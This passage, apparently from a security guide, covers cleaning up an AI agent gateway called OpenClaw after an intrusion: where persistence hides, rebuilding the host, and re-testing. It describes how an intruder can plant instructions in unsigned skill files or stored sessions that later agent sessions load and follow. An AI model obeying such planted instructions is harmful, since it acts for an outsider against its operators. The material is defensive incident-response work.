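| Where to look | What an intruder could leave | What to do |
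|---|---|---|
| Paired devices and nodes | A laptop with administrator scope | Remove any device whose owner can't identify it |
| Allowlists | The intruder's chat account | Match every permanent identifier to a current user |
| Scheduled jobs | An instruction that runs at night | Delete jobs that no current employee recognizes |
| Configuration | A disabled sandbox or an added plugin | Compare it with a copy from before the intrusion |
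| Command approvals | A program that can run without asking | Clear the list and approve programs again |
| Skills and context files | Instructions that new sessions load | Reinstall them from a trusted source |
| Stored sessions | Text that misleads the agent later | Archive them and start new sessions |

Skills are easy to overlook because they may be plain text. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw loaded a skill's instruction file into the model's context without checking a signature, and that the model had no way to distinguish an outsider's instructions from the operator's. An intruder who edited one of these files could influence later sessions without a credential.

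The administrator should inspect the copied records before starting the gateway again. A gateway that listens only on loopback can still run its scheduled jobs, and one of them might send the new credentials to the intruder.

These checks would be enough for a limited credential, such as the intern's, but not for the developer's. The developer can run shell commands on the host, so the intruder may have altered the records or installed a program outside OpenClaw. The company should rebuild the host from a clean system image and restore only settings that someone has reviewed. It should do the same for the build Mac, because the developer's write scope may have allowed commands there too. Any backup the company uses must predate the intrusion, which may have begun before the first suspicious log entry.

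Before reopening the gateway, the administrator reruns all the tests, adds one for the method the intruder used, and runs `openclaw security audit --deep`. OpenClaw advises restoring access with the narrowest arrangement that works and making one change at a time, so that the administrator can tell which change made a test fail. It also recommends testing the rollback steps in advance. For a realistic drill, the administrator can add an unknown device, an extra allowlist entry and a job scheduled for midnight to the test copy, then check whether a colleague following the procedure finds all three.
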